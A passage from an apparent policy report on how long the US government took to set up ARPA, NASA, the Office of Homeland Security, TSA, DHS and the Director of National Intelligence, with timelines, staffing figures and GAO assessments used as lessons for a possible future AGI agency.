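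On 6 December the first complete Vanguard rocket rose about a yard off its launch pad in Florida, fell back and exploded. The satellite it carried weighed less than two kilograms. Portree says this failure gave new impetus to the idea of a national space programme. On 30 December Killian sent Eisenhower a memorandum on how to organise one.

The Army put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958, 84 days after receiving the order. It could do this because it already had the rocket and the engineers at Huntsville and borrowed a scientific instrument from the Vanguard program. The United States had therefore answered the most visible part of the Soviet challenge before ARPA or NASA existed. If the Army had received the order promptly in October and the work had taken as long, Explorer would have flown around New Year.

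### ARPA: four months by directive

Neil McElroy became defense secretary five days after Sputnik. He had run the soap company Procter & Gamble and was new to government. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had a claim to space, and each suspected that whoever developed the new weapons would get to operate them.

McElroy considered several ways of imposing order. The physicist Ernest Lawrence and the chemical executive Charles Thomas visited him and discussed a new Manhattan Project for space, which he thought infeasible in peacetime. They also urged him to create a strong research agency that would report directly to the secretary, and he liked that idea much more. On 6 November he asked his lawyers whether he could create the agency without new legislation, and they said he could. He told a congressional committee about the plan on 20 November, day 47.

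It took another 79 days to open the agency, and the services caused much of the delay. They tried to limit it to satellites and missile defence, and to stop it from signing contracts or running laboratories. The Air Force told McElroy that he had no legal power to let the agency do either. While he was in Europe in December, the Air Force set up its own space directorate, which he then made it withdraw. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected in writing. According to ARPA's commissioned history, McElroy probably could not have won without Eisenhower, who had been angry for years about rivalry between the services and endorsed the new agency in his State of the Union message.

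McElroy next met resistance in Congress. He had not asked it to create ARPA, but he needed $10 million, and his request mentioned building research facilities. Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, objected that the request bypassed his committee and questioned whether a secretary could create an operating agency. The two sides settled on a law that let the secretary carry out advanced research but did not mention ARPA. The agency's future was uncertain enough that L. P. Gise, the department's choice for chief administrator, took the job only after being promised another if ARPA did not survive.

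McElroy issued the directive on 7 February 1958, and the law authorising the work followed on 12 February. He avoided a long debate over a founding statute, but he still had to bargain with the services and two sets of congressional committees.

To calm the services, ARPA's founders agreed to keep the agency small, let the services handle most of its contracts, and give it no laboratories of its own. Its first staff came mainly from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that quickly recruited people from industry to staff ARPA. By June 1959 ARPA had about 70 professionals. Its first director, Roy Johnson, was a General Electric executive who gave up a salary of $158,000 for one of $18,000. He had no technical background, which troubled Killian and other scientists at the White House.

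Those few people had about half a billion dollars to spend in ARPA's first full financial year, and the services had already begun many of ARPA's projects. On 17 August 1958, little more than six months after opening, ARPA tried to put a probe into orbit around the Moon, but the Air Force rocket exploded after 77 seconds. The attempt shows how soon a small office can reach the launch stage if another organization supplies the rockets.

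It is less clear that ARPA ever reached working capability in space. *ARPA is born*, a short note by DARPA, as the agency is now called, lists space technology, missile defence and solid rocket fuels as its first research areas. McElroy wanted ARPA to stop the services from duplicating each other's space projects, and it controlled those projects for about a year. But the services stayed hostile and often called for ARPA to be abolished. By 1960, NASA and the services had taken over most of its space projects. Johnson, who had fought to keep a large military space programme, left disillusioned in late 1959. ARPA survived by working on missile defence, the detection of nuclear tests and materials research.

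### NASA: ten months to a law

Many scientists did not want the Defense Department to run space research. They feared that the research would serve only military ends and that secrecy would hinder work with other countries. The dispute resembled the one in 1946 over civilian control of atomic energy, but this time the president supported civilian control before hearings on NASA's founding law began.

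Speed was one reason for building NASA out of an existing agency. Killian's advisers compared four options in February 1958, and Paul Johnston, who directed a professional institute for aeronautical scientists, summarised them in a memorandum on 21 February. He wrote that creating a new agency would take too long. The AEC had support in Congress but knew nothing about space. ARPA could start with little new legislation, but military interests might crowd out science. The fourth option was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian agency founded in 1915 that did research on aircraft. Johnston thought space was a logical next step for it.

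Killian and two other officials formally recommended NACA on 5 March, and Eisenhower agreed at once. He sent his proposal to Congress on 2 April, day 180, nearly halfway between Sputnik and NASA's opening. Members of Congress had already introduced numerous space bills, each proposing a different policy.

Congress then moved quickly. Members introduced versions of Eisenhower's bill in both chambers on 14 April, and hearings began the next day. The House passed its version on 2 June and the Senate on 16 June. The main disagreement was over a policy board that the Senate wanted to place above the agency. Eisenhower thought the board would take over some of his powers. Johnson met him on 7 July and suggested that the president chair it, which settled the matter. Eilene Galloway, an analyst at the Library of Congress, persuaded legislators to call the body an "administration" instead of an "agency".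 According to NASA's account of its founding, this was meant to give the body broader authority to coordinate with other departments.

Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July, day 298. The bill had taken 106 days from introduction to signature, whereas atomic energy legislation had taken 302 days from the first bill. In an interview for the Space.com article *50 Years Ago*, Galloway attributed the speed to cooperation between a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. In the same article, the historian Ted Spitzmiller describes concessions by Johnson, who became less insistent on the military side of space, and by Eisenhower, who accepted a larger national organisation than he had wanted.

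There was also less to fight about in 1958 than in 1946, when Congress was deciding who would control the country's nuclear weapons. The Defense Department kept its military space work, and ARPA could manage the rest in the meantime, much as the Army had managed the atomic plants. The government also postponed some of the hardest bargaining. On 19 August the Defense Department agreed to hand over its non-military space projects, but it put off the transfers until NASA was in place.

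NASA's leaders also won confirmation easily. On 8 August, Eisenhower nominated Keith Glennan, the president of an engineering college in Cleveland, as administrator and NACA's director, Hugh Dryden, as deputy. The Senate confirmed both men six days later, whereas Truman's atomic energy commissioners had waited 163 days between being named and being confirmed. Glennan and Dryden took office on 19 August. The Act allowed up to 90 days for the changeover, and Glennan completed it in 64.

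| Stage | ARPA | Days after Sputnik | NASA | Days after Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political decision | McElroy announces his plan, 20 November 1957 | 47 | Eisenhower approves the use of NACA, 5 March 1958 | 152 |
| Legal authority | Directive, 7 February 1958 | 126 | Act signed, 29 July 1958 | 298 |
| Leader in post | Johnson appointed, 7 February 1958 | 126 | Glennan takes office, 19 August 1958 | 319 |
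| Opening day | 7 February 1958 | 126 | 1 October 1958 | 362 |

ARPA got legal authority 79 days after McElroy settled on a plan, and NASA got it 146 days after Eisenhower did. This 67-day difference accounts for only part of the gap between the agencies' total times. The rest of the gap arose because McElroy decided more than three months before Eisenhower did.

### Eight thousand people overnight

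NACA had 7,966 paid employees on 30 September 1958. The next day they became NASA employees, doing the same jobs in the same buildings. NASA's *65 Years Ago* describes a film in which Glennan had assured them that the change should not affect their daily lives. NASA also inherited three large laboratories, two small test sites and an annual budget of about $100 million. Its headquarters, in a historic house near the White House, had about 170 people.

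The transfer greatly reduced the number of people NASA had to hire. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) gives staff numbers for every half-year, excluding temporary employees. These figures make it possible to distinguish most of the new arrivals from the people who came in the largest transfer.

| Year | Permanent staff who joined during the year | Permanent staff at the end of the year |
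|---|---|---|
| 1958, from October | 936 | 8,326 |
| 1959 | 1,977 | 9,496 |
| 1960 | 3,061, plus 4,256 transferred from the Army | 15,682 |
| 1961 | 4,184 | 18,454 |
| 1962 | 8,434 | 24,758 |
| 1963 | 7,702 | 29,482 |

NASA did not recruit its 8,000th permanent employee until the second half of 1961. At the rate it actually hired, it would have needed about three years to find as many people as it inherited overnight. (The true figure is a little longer, because the new arrivals in 1958 probably include a small group from the Navy, and some of the recruits had left by then.)

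NASA's early hiring was limited by its budget, which stayed below $1 billion until the 1962 financial year, so it does not show that the government was incapable of hiring faster. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for a programme to land a man on the Moon within the decade, and NASA's funding rose. NASA took on more permanent staff in 1962 alone than NACA had employed in total. Of the figures here, this one best supports the view that a state can expand quickly, although by 1962 NASA had laboratories to put people in and experienced managers to supervise them.

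### What was missing on opening day

NACA's engineers knew a lot about wind tunnels and high-speed flight, but they had never run a space programme. They did their research themselves and had little experience of large contracts. NASA mostly paid companies to design and build things, and by the 1962 financial year about 90% of its spending went to outside suppliers. Van Nimmen and colleagues write that this change overloaded NASA's administration so seriously that staff in the early years kept only essential records.

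NASA and its contractors together employed 46,700 people in 1960 and 411,000 in 1965. Contractors made up 92% of the 1965 total, so counting only NASA's own employees would greatly understate how many people the government had organised to explore space.

NASA got some of what it lacked from other parts of the government. On its opening day Eisenhower signed an order moving several space projects and their money to NASA. About 150 people from the Navy's Vanguard team followed on 30 November. In December 1958 the Army handed over the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which had helped to build Explorer 1. The California Institute of Technology continued to run the laboratory under contract, so the staff kept the same employer. By the end of the year such transfers had brought in 420 employees and 2,300 contractor staff.

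The group that was most valuable to NASA, and hardest to get, was the Army's team of rocket designers at Huntsville. Its leader was Wernher von Braun, who had developed the V-2 missile for Germany during the war. The team had launched Explorer 1 and was starting work on Saturn, a much larger rocket. NASA asked for about half of the team in late 1958. *An Administrative History of NASA, 1958-1963* (Rosholt, 1966) describes this as an attempted transfer, in contrast to the successful transfer of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A year later NASA secured the whole team and the Saturn project, and the staff moved to NASA on 1 July 1960.

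The personnel records show the mass transfer of 4,256 people from the Army agency to NASA in July 1960, 33 months after Sputnik and 21 months after NASA opened. However, *65 Years Ago* lists elements of the agency among what NASA had absorbed by the end of 1958. The July 1960 transfer accounts for more than half of NASA's growth in permanent staff between its opening day and the end of 1960.

Transferring existing staff to a new agency can be slow, as the history of the von Braun team shows. NACA moved into NASA intact because nobody in the government had much reason to keep it. Von Braun's rocket engineers also already had salaries and workshops, but the Army wanted to keep them. When an employer doesn't want to lose the people a new agency needs, the dispute over moving them can take longer than passing the law that creates the agency.

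NASA took over important ARPA projects, but nearly all of its initial staff came from NACA. It is therefore misleading to think of NASA as a continuation of ARPA, as a reader might from Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, which says that ARPA's work on achieving a presence in space "was spun off within the first year to become NASA".

### When NASA could do its job

NASA opened within a year of Sputnik, so its creation does not show that the government needs several years to respond to a technological shock, as people sometimes claim. The agency could also direct some space missions almost immediately. Ten days after it opened, the Air Force launched a probe called Pioneer 1 towards the Moon under NASA's direction. The Air Force had also started the project, so NASA's role at that point was mainly to oversee it. The probe fell short of the Moon but climbed to about 70,000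 miles, then a record, and confirmed the existence of belts of radiation around the Earth.

The claim is right for human spaceflight. Alan Shepard became the first American in space on 5 May 1961, 43 months after Sputnik and 31 months after NASA opened. His flight lasted about 15 minutes and did not reach orbit. John Glenn orbited the Earth in February 1962, more than four years after Sputnik.

NASA spent little of that time getting organised. Engineers at its Langley laboratory in Virginia had studied the problem since 1952, when they still worked for NACA. Glennan approved a project in the first full week of October 1958, and NASA formally created a team called the Space Task Group on 5 November. Within a fortnight the group had sent specifications for a one-person capsule to 20 companies. On 9 January 1959, 100 days after opening, NASA chose the McDonnell Aircraft Corporation to build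 the capsule. NASA's chronology dates the selection of the first seven astronauts to 2 April.

From then on the work was largely engineering. McDonnell had to build the capsule, and NASA had to make it and its rocket safe enough to carry a person. Shepard flew 28 months after McDonnell won the contract. *Appendix E Personnel Growth* shows that the team grew from 45 people in October 1958 to 508 by the end of 1959 and 794 in June 1961. It had several hundred people well before the flight, but these figures don't show whether a larger team would have flown sooner.

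The new administration could still have cancelled Project Mercury. When James Webb took over from Glennan in February 1961, Kennedy had a report critical of NASA's programme. Webb recalls in the foreword to Rosholt's history that scientists in particular were seriously questioning whether the project should continue, less than three months before Shepard flew. Webb and his two senior colleagues decided to support it without reservation. An agency that takes three years to become useful will often go through a change of president before then.

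Larger rockets took longer still. Van Nimmen and colleagues judge that the United States was at least four years behind the Soviet Union in propulsion in 1957, although Explorer 1 followed the first Sputnik by only four months. No reorganization of agencies could have closed that gap within a year. The July 1969 Moon landing is a worse measure of institutional delay because Kennedy did not set that goal until 1961.

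The 140 days that Eisenhower took to settle on a proposal for NASA may have kept the United States from putting the first human in space, even though the engineering took much longer. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space on 12 April 1961, 23 days before Shepard flew. Eisenhower had first spoken of a civilian space agency on 13 November 1957. If he had sent Congress his proposal that day, and every later step had taken as long as it did, NASA would have opened in the middle of May 1958 and Shepard would have flown in December 1960. But the engineering might not have moved forward by the full 140 days, and the Soviet Union might have hurried if it had seen the Americans getting close, as it had with the first Sputnik.

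## 2001 to 2025: airport security and the Department of Homeland Security

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and within 18 months the US government had created three bodies to help prevent another attack. President George W. Bush set up an Office of Homeland Security in the White House by executive order 27 days after the attacks. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) after 69 days and gave it a year to put federal screeners in every commercial airport. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), a merger of 22 existing agencies and offices, opened after 536 days, about three weeks more than the AEC had needed after Hiroshima. TSA had to hire almost all of its staff, whereas almost all of DHS's initial staff were transferred.

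Much of the design work for DHS predated the attacks. In February 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission, a federal panel on national security, recommended a National Homeland Security Agency. In March Representative Mac Thornberry introduced a bill to create one from the Customs Service, the Border Patrol, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and several smaller offices. Congress held hearings on the bill but took no further action, according to the Department of Homeland Security's documentary history. More than 40 agencies were doing homeland security work at the time, drawing on about 2,000 separate accounts. The plan saved little time after the attacks because the president did not want to use it at first.

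### What the White House office could order

Bush announced the Office of Homeland Security on 20 September and chose Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, to run it. Bush signed the order creating the office on 8 October, and Ridge started that day with about a dozen assistants. Ridge did not need Senate confirmation because he was a White House adviser. Bush paid for the office with $25.5 million from an emergency fund, so it could start without waiting for Congress.

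*Executive Order 13228* (Bush, 2001) made the Office of Homeland Security responsible for coordinating federal efforts against terrorism inside the United States. Agencies had to share their information on terrorist threats with the office, as far as the law allowed. The office could also review their emergency plans, coordinate exercises and propose new laws. Its head, Tom Ridge, could advise agencies on their budgets and tell the White House budget director how much money he thought they needed, but the order did not oblige anyone to follow his advice. It also left every agency's existing powers unchanged, so Ridge could not, for example, order the Coast Guard to move a ship.

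Executive orders can be stronger than the one that created Ridge's office. *Homeland Security* (Relyea 2003), a Congressional Research Service study, compares Ridge's office with the Office of War Mobilization, which Franklin Roosevelt created by order in 1943. Roosevelt's order let the director, James Byrnes, issue directives to federal agencies and required the agencies to carry them out. Roosevelt had a world war to justify this, but he used the same kind of legal document as Bush. Bush could probably have given Ridge much more authority over the executive branch without waiting for Congress.

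Ridge instead depended on persuasion and his access to the president, which was enough for some small jobs. He got a Coast Guard cutter to stay longer in New York harbour and found money for the Postal Service to buy equipment to irradiate mail that might contain anthrax. He did badly when an agency had something to lose. In late December his aides proposed combining the agencies that guarded the border, and opponents included five Cabinet departments. The Pentagon suspended air patrols over New York without consulting him. A Pentagon official explained, "We don't tell the Office of Homeland Security about recommendations, only about decisions."

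The office also had few staff whose main loyalty was to it. By mid-December 2001 it planned to have a staff of 186, about 170 of them on temporary loan from other agencies.

Ridge had been able to start immediately because he was a presidential adviser, but that status caused him problems in spring 2002. Presidents traditionally do not let their advisers testify to Congress, and Ridge refused several requests. One House subcommittee chairman threatened to withhold money from the president's staff. As Relyea recounts, a *New York Times* editorial that May argued that Ridge had lost his disputes with other officials partly because he had built no support in Congress.

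The Office of Homeland Security produced a five-level system of terrorism alerts in March 2002 and a national strategy in July. If its job was only to write a strategy, it had done that ten months after the attacks. But Bush had said it would also lead and oversee the national effort, and it never had the powers to do so.

### Fifty-six thousand screeners

Before the attacks, airlines paid private companies to screen passengers. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which Bush signed on 19 November 2001, gave the job to a new agency, TSA. It had until 19 November 2002 to replace the passenger screeners with federal employees, and until the end of that year to do the same for baggage screeners.

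TSA began with 12 employees. It borrowed executives from private companies and other parts of the government, and organised them into working groups called "Go-Teams". The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration’s Management Controls Over the Screener Recruitment* (2005) found that many of these executives knew a lot about business but almost nothing about federal contracting.

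TSA could not hire all the screeners it needed by itself, so in January 2002 it asked companies to bid for the recruitment work. It did not know how many screeners it needed, so it told bidders to assume between 28,000 and more than 50,000. On 25 February it chose NCS Pearson, a testing company, which proposed to hire 30,000 people over 32 weeks using its existing offices. The company expected almost all applicants to be suitable.

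| | NCS Pearson's proposal, February 2002 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners hired | 30,000 | 56,267 |
| Applicants assessed | About 35,000 | More than nine times the original estimate |
| Where they were assessed | The company's existing offices | About 150 temporary centres |
| Cost of the contract | $104 million | $741 million |
| Cost per screener hired | About $3,500 | About $13,200 |

Within a month of signing the contract with NCS Pearson, TSA decided that applicants should not have to drive more than two hours to an assessment centre. It told the company to open temporary centres, apparently without working out what they would cost. TSA did not produce a schedule of when each airport would get federal screeners until 14 June. Officials were still redesigning the checkpoints and arguing about how many machines and people each airport should have, and their estimates of the total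 staff ranged from 60,000 to 90,000. NCS Pearson could not begin recruiting until almost halfway through the contract, and then had to assess far more people in less than half the time it had planned for.

The company assessed some applicants in resort hotels, including one with a spa in Telluride, Colorado, and two senators asked for an investigation. Government auditors identified $298 million of expenses without adequate supporting documents. TSA eventually settled for $741 million, $144 million less than the company had billed. The inspector general could not say how much less the original plan would have cost, because hiring nearly twice as many screeners would have raised the cost anyway.

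Even so, TSA met both deadlines. At its peak, in autumn 2002, it was hiring about 5,000 screeners a week. NASA took about three years to recruit its first 8,000 permanent employees, a number TSA would have reached in less than two weeks at that rate. TSA finished hiring 476 days after the attacks, before most of DHS's agencies had joined the department.

TSA's hiring is the best evidence in these cases that the US government can hire very quickly. Congress set a firm deadline, and TSA had money and an estimated 1.7 million applications, about 30 for each job. But screening was an existing job, with equipment and procedures already in place at hundreds of airports, and recruits could learn it in weeks. A large pool of applicants would be much less useful to an agency that needed a few hundred leading AI researchers.

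### Who had checked the screeners?

TSA hired screeners faster than it vetted them. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004) describes TSA's plan to run four checks on each screener and complete two of them before training began. One compared the applicant's fingerprints with the FBI's criminal records and took two or three days. The other was a commercial search of criminal, credit and terrorist-watchlist data and took seven to ten days. The remaining two checks, which covered matters such as past employment and references, could take ten weeks or longer, so TSA planned to finish them after the screener had started work.

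TSA began setting up a security office in March and April 2002, after background checks had already begun, and the office soon fell behind. The inspector general's staff could find both the start date and the date of the fingerprint decision for 193 screeners, and 131 of them had started work before the decision. In February 2003 TSA collected more than 500 boxes of paperwork from NCS Pearson. The boxes held original forms for more than 20,000 screeners, which the company had never sent to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal agency responsible for the slowest check.

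By June 2003, TSA's contractors had started OPM investigations of thousands of people who were not on the payroll. These made up 56% of the OPM investigations the contractors had started. The inspector general estimated that unnecessary checks had cost more than $7 million.

At the end of May 2003, five months after the second deadline, 35,480 of 53,505 screeners were still waiting for the OPM check to be finished or for someone to judge the result. The Associated Press article *Official cites lax security in hiring of screeners* quoted the inspector general as saying that TSA had hired 85 convicted felons, whom it later fired. TSA was slow to act even when it knew of a problem. At one airport, 12 of 13 disqualified screeners kept their badges for 89 to 255 days after TSA rejected them.

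TSA also dismissed some screeners by mistake. Between about March and July 2003, 309 dismissed screeners challenged the decision, and TSA reinstated 129 of them.

After a congressional subcommittee set another deadline, TSA added staff and cleared nearly all of the backlog by 1 October 2003. That was 750 days after the attacks and nine months after the end of the hiring campaign. (In fairness to TSA, its four checks were stricter than the old system, which had required only the fingerprint check.)

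The AEC had taken a similar shortcut in 1947, but with people who had already worked for the Manhattan Project, while many of TSA's recruits were unknown to the agency. TSA's screeners did not have security clearances, so an unsuitable one could let a weapon through but had no access to secret designs. An AGI agency that hired people before checking them would take a much larger risk.

Between July and November 2003, inspectors tried to get forbidden items past federal screeners at hundreds of airports. Government Executive's *Covert tests reveal airport screening failures* (2004) reports that the tests revealed problems in most aspects of passenger and baggage screening. Most of the results remained secret, so outsiders could not judge how good the federal screeners were or whether they did better than the private ones had.

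### The department that Bush did not want

Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, introduced a bill for a homeland security department on 11 October 2001, 30 days after the attacks. It closely resembled Thornberry's bill from the spring, and the Republican Arlen Specter co-sponsored it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the administration did not initially want a new department and tried the more modest White House office first. The Senate held hearings on Lieberman's bill, but the bill then stalled.

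Existing agencies could get more money before any reorganisation. In February 2002 Bush proposed $37.7 billion for homeland security in the following financial year, nearly double the previous year's $19.5 billion.

By spring Ridge was obviously struggling. On 11 April Bush's budget director, Mitchell Daniels, told a Senate committee that the president might eventually accept a department. Twelve days later a small group including Daniels, Ridge, the White House chief of staff and the White House counsel began drafting a plan in secret. The secrecy was probably sensible, since Cabinet departments had attacked Ridge's much smaller proposal for the border as soon as they heard of it. Bush announced the plan on 6 June.

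He also began preparing for the department before Congress had agreed to create it. On 20 June he set up a Transition Planning Office under Ridge, with staff from the White House and the agencies he wanted to move. Its divisions matched those of the future department. This gave the government five months of planning that did not add to the lead time.

The House of Representatives passed Bush's bill on 26 July, 32 days after its introduction. The Senate took until 19 November, mainly because of a dispute over employees' rights. Bush wanted the department's managers to have more freedom to hire, pay, move and dismiss people than civil service rules allowed. He also wanted to keep the power to exclude staff from union bargaining on national security grounds. Democrats narrowly controlled the Senate, and most of them sided with the unions, which wanted employees to keep the protections they had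 in their old agencies. Neither side gave way during September and October. Republicans won control of the Senate in the elections of 5 November, and two weeks later the outgoing Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 9, largely on Bush's terms.

Transferring existing staff to a new agency speeds up its opening but can delay the law that creates it. The staff already have unions, pay scales and legal protections, and Congress may have to decide which of these they keep.

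DHS had no working personnel system even after the argument was won. In August 2003, nine months after the law passed, Ridge was still developing one with the unions (Government Executive, *Report says communication hallmark of successful agency reorganizations*, 2003). DHS planned a Labor Relations Board in 2005 and later decided not to create it.

| Stage | Date | Days after the attacks | Days since the previous stage |
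|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberman introduces his bill | 11 October 2001 | 30 | 30 |
| White House group starts drafting | 23 April 2002 | 224 | 194 |
| Political decision: Bush proposes the department | 6 June 2002 | 268 | 44 |
| House passes the bill | 26 July 2002 | 318 | 50 |
| Senate passes the bill | 19 November 2002 | 434 | 116 |
| Legal authority: Bush signs the Act | 25 November 2002 | 440 | 6 |
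| Leader in post: Ridge takes office | 24 January 2003 | 500 | 60 |
| Opening day: most agencies transfer | 1 March 2003 | 536 | 36 |

The longest gap, 194 days, came before the White House began to write a proposal. A bill was already in the Senate, but the president did not support it while he waited to see whether a smaller office would be enough. Trying the smaller office first was reasonable, but this period accounts for more than a third of the lead time, compared with about a fifth for the dispute in the Senate.

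The government set up the department quickly after Bush signed the Act. He sent Congress a plan with dates for the transfers the same day. The department legally came into existence on 24 January, when Ridge became its first secretary, though at that point it was little more than his office. On 1 March it received the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Secret Service, FEMA, TSA and most of the other agencies it was due to absorb.

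GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, estimated that the merger involved about 170,000 people. Federal News Network's *Transforming homeland security* puts the figure at about 200,000, from 12 departments. DHS was far larger on opening day than the AEC or NASA by either count, yet it opened only 96 days after Bush signed the law.

### What changed on opening day

Most of DHS's employees did the same work on 2 March 2003 as they had done on 28 February. Coast Guard crews still had their ships, and Secret Service agents still guarded the president. DHS had working capability immediately if that meant continuing these jobs, but Bush had proposed the department so that these agencies would work together. One of the four main divisions in his plan was supposed to combine intelligence from the whole government into a single daily picture of threats, an ability that none of the agencies that joined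 DHS already had.

The merger also broke up some of the agencies it transferred. In January 2003 Bush amended his plan so that it divided the Immigration and Naturalization Service and the Customs Service between two new bureaus, one for the border and one for enforcement inside the country. Employees of the old agencies had new colleagues who used different procedures and computer systems.

The air marshals, armed officers who travel on passenger planes, moved three times in two years. They went from the Federal Aviation Administration to TSA in November 2001, into DHS with TSA in March 2003, and to the new enforcement bureau that November. Government Executive's *Air marshals under review following inspector general’s investigation* (2004) reports that the inspector general found delays in their training, inconsistent shooting courses and lapses in renewing pistol qualifications. The moves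 may not have caused these problems, but they probably didn't make them easier to fix.

### Where "five to seven years" comes from

People often cite GAO for the claim that a government merger takes five to seven years, a figure that predates DHS. In September 2002, while the Senate was still debating the department, GAO invited people who had managed or studied large mergers to discuss lessons for the government. GAO (2002), a summary of that discussion, mentions in brackets earlier GAO work on successful programmes of major change in large companies and public bodies. These programmes often took at least five to seven years to be fully implemented and to change the organisation's culture permanently.

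That is a demanding standard, and a poor guide to when an organisation can start doing its job. A merged company can sell its products for years while employees from the two old firms still distrust each other. It would therefore be a mistake to use this figure as the time an AGI agency would need to become operational. The figure also excludes programmes that failed. Later versions dropped the reference to culture. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2007), for instance, says that successful transformations of large organisations "can take at least 5 to 7 years to achieve".

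GAO also reports from the same discussion that productivity and effectiveness usually fall immediately after a big private merger, because managers are busy with the reorganisation and employees worry about their own positions. A government that merged several agencies in response to an AGI emergency might therefore be less capable for a while than if it had left them alone. The participants advised deciding quickly and accepting that about one decision in five would be wrong.

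### Reorganising around Hurricane Katrina

DHS kept changing its structure for four years after it opened. Michael Chertoff, who succeeded Ridge in February 2005, ordered a review that involved more than 250 employees in 18 teams. On 13 July he announced a reorganization that abolished three of the department's five original directorates and put the heads of the main agencies directly under the secretary. It also moved preparedness, which includes planning and training for disasters, from FEMA to a new directorate.

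Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast at the end of August, after Chertoff had announced this reorganisation but before it took effect on 1 October. The storm killed more than a thousand people and flooded New Orleans for weeks. The federal response was slow and confused. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, critics blamed FEMA's poor planning and communication almost directly on the merger.

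The timing gives this criticism some support. Katrina came 30 months after the department opened, well within the period when GAO's experts would have expected a merger to be distracting. FEMA had also lost its independence and joined a department founded to stop terrorists. But FEMA had management problems before it joined, and nobody can know how an independent FEMA would have handled such a large disaster. The 2005 reorganisation cannot be to blame, because it had not yet happened.

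Congress responded in October 2006 with a law that reversed part of the reorganisation. It returned most of the preparedness work to FEMA, made FEMA's head the president's main adviser on emergencies, and prohibited further reorganisation of the agency without an act of Congress. The changes took effect on 31 March 2007. FEMA had been without its preparedness work for 18 months, about as long as the government had taken to create DHS.

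### Twenty-two years on the High-Risk List

GAO keeps a list of federal programmes that it considers especially vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement, or in need of major change. It added the creation of DHS in January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved and when there was hardly any performance to judge. *Homeland Security* (Walker, 2007), testimony by the head of GAO at the time, gives three reasons for the listing: DHS had to combine 22 agencies, many of them already had problems, and failure could seriously harm the country's security and economy.

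GAO's list is therefore a poor guide to whether an organisation is working. It has also included Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for older people, which pay for benefits every day. GAO lists a programme when the stakes are high and its management is weak or untested, and an important programme can fit that description for decades.

DHS stayed on the list mostly because of administrative problems. In 2007 Walker reported that the department had never obtained a clean audit of its accounts and had neither an overall strategy for integrating its agencies nor a team dedicated to the task. It had drafted a plan to correct its problems but had not finished it. GAO's auditors also complained of long waits for documents and interviews. Later that year GAO assessed 14 areas of DHS's work and found that the department had generally made more progress in its missions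 than in its management.

The Center for Public Integrity's *DHS still getting up to speed* (2008) was more critical, noting that DHS had no comprehensive plan for its transformation by its fifth anniversary and struggled to direct money towards the greatest risks. The second criticism is more serious, because deciding which risks matter most was a large part of the reason for having one department.

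DHS improved slowly after that. GAO's *DHS Management* concludes that the department had its key homeland security operations in place by September 2011, ten years after the attacks. In 2013 GAO stopped treating the whole merger as high-risk and narrowed the listing to four management functions: finance, personnel, information technology, and buying equipment and services. DHS received a clean opinion on its financial statements that year and in each of the next five. But in 2018 its employees had the lowest engagement score of the 20 largest federal agencies in the government's staff survey.

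To leave the list, an agency has to meet five criteria: committed leaders, an action plan, a system for monitoring progress, enough people and resources to fix the problems, and evidence that the fixes are working. GAO's *High Risk* (2019) found that DHS fully met the first three and partly met the other two. DHS had also achieved 17 of the 30 specific results that it and GAO had agreed it should reach. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2021) found that DHS still met three of the five criteria and had achieved 18 of the 30 results. DHS had good plans and attentive leaders, but it was short of trained staff and modern accounting systems.

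It remained on the list in 2025. Currie (2025), in *Department of Homeland Security*, testimony by a GAO director that March, describes a listing that now covers only information technology and finance. DHS still had to strengthen its information security and replace old financial systems in several of its agencies, while managing an annual budget of about $60 billion. It had not fully carried out 459 of GAO's recommendations. (GAO had made about 2,800 by 2019, and DHS had by then followed more than three-quarters of them.)

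In February 2025 GAO added federal disaster assistance to the list as a separate area, partly as a criticism of FEMA, which has had trouble sending enough qualified staff to disasters. Disasters had also become more frequent and expensive, and more than 30 federal bodies share the work of recovery. GAO updates the list too slowly for it to be much help in tracking sudden changes in capability, such as the recent staff losses at DHS's cybersecurity agency.

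GAO's judgement about 2011 is the most useful of these for dating DHS's working capability, but it gives only a latest possible date, because GAO was looking back after ten years and some operations had been running for most of that time. A case for an earlier date would start with the end of the FEMA reorganisation in March 2007, five and a half years after the attacks. According to Federal News Network, the department's defenders cited the absence of another attack on American soil as evidence that it had worked. That is weak evidence, since the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the war in Afghanistan may have done more to prevent one.

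## 2004 to 2020: four later bodies that test whether the famous cases are typical

The AEC, NASA and DHS are easy to remember because they were large and followed obvious shocks, so they might be a poor guide to how long governments usually take. Four later and mostly smaller American bodies provide a check: the Director of National Intelligence, US Cyber Command, the US Space Force, and Operation Warp Speed, the programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. They opened 4 to 18 months after the event or order that starts the count, so the famous cases were not unusually slow to open. Later stages varied far more in length. Regulators had authorised Warp Speed vaccines within 11 months, while Cyber Command took almost nine years to complete its teams.

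### The Director of National Intelligence

Until 2005 the Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA and was also responsible for managing the other intelligence agencies, most of which belonged to other departments. In 1955 a study for Congress recommended that the director let a deputy run the CIA and concentrate on coordination. Later studies returned to the idea for five decades, according to the *History* published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which eventually resulted from it. In July 2004 the independent 9/11 Commission called for a national intelligence director.

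The government then moved quickly. In August, Bush signed four executive orders that went as far as he could without legislation. The House and Senate passed different bills and negotiated a compromise, which he signed on 17 December, five months after the report. In February he nominated John Negroponte, the ambassador to Iraq, to lead the office, which began work on 22 April 2005.

That was nine months after the commission's report but 43 months after the attacks. The longer figure includes the years it took to produce the report, which count towards the lead time of any government that waits for an inquiry before it reorganises.

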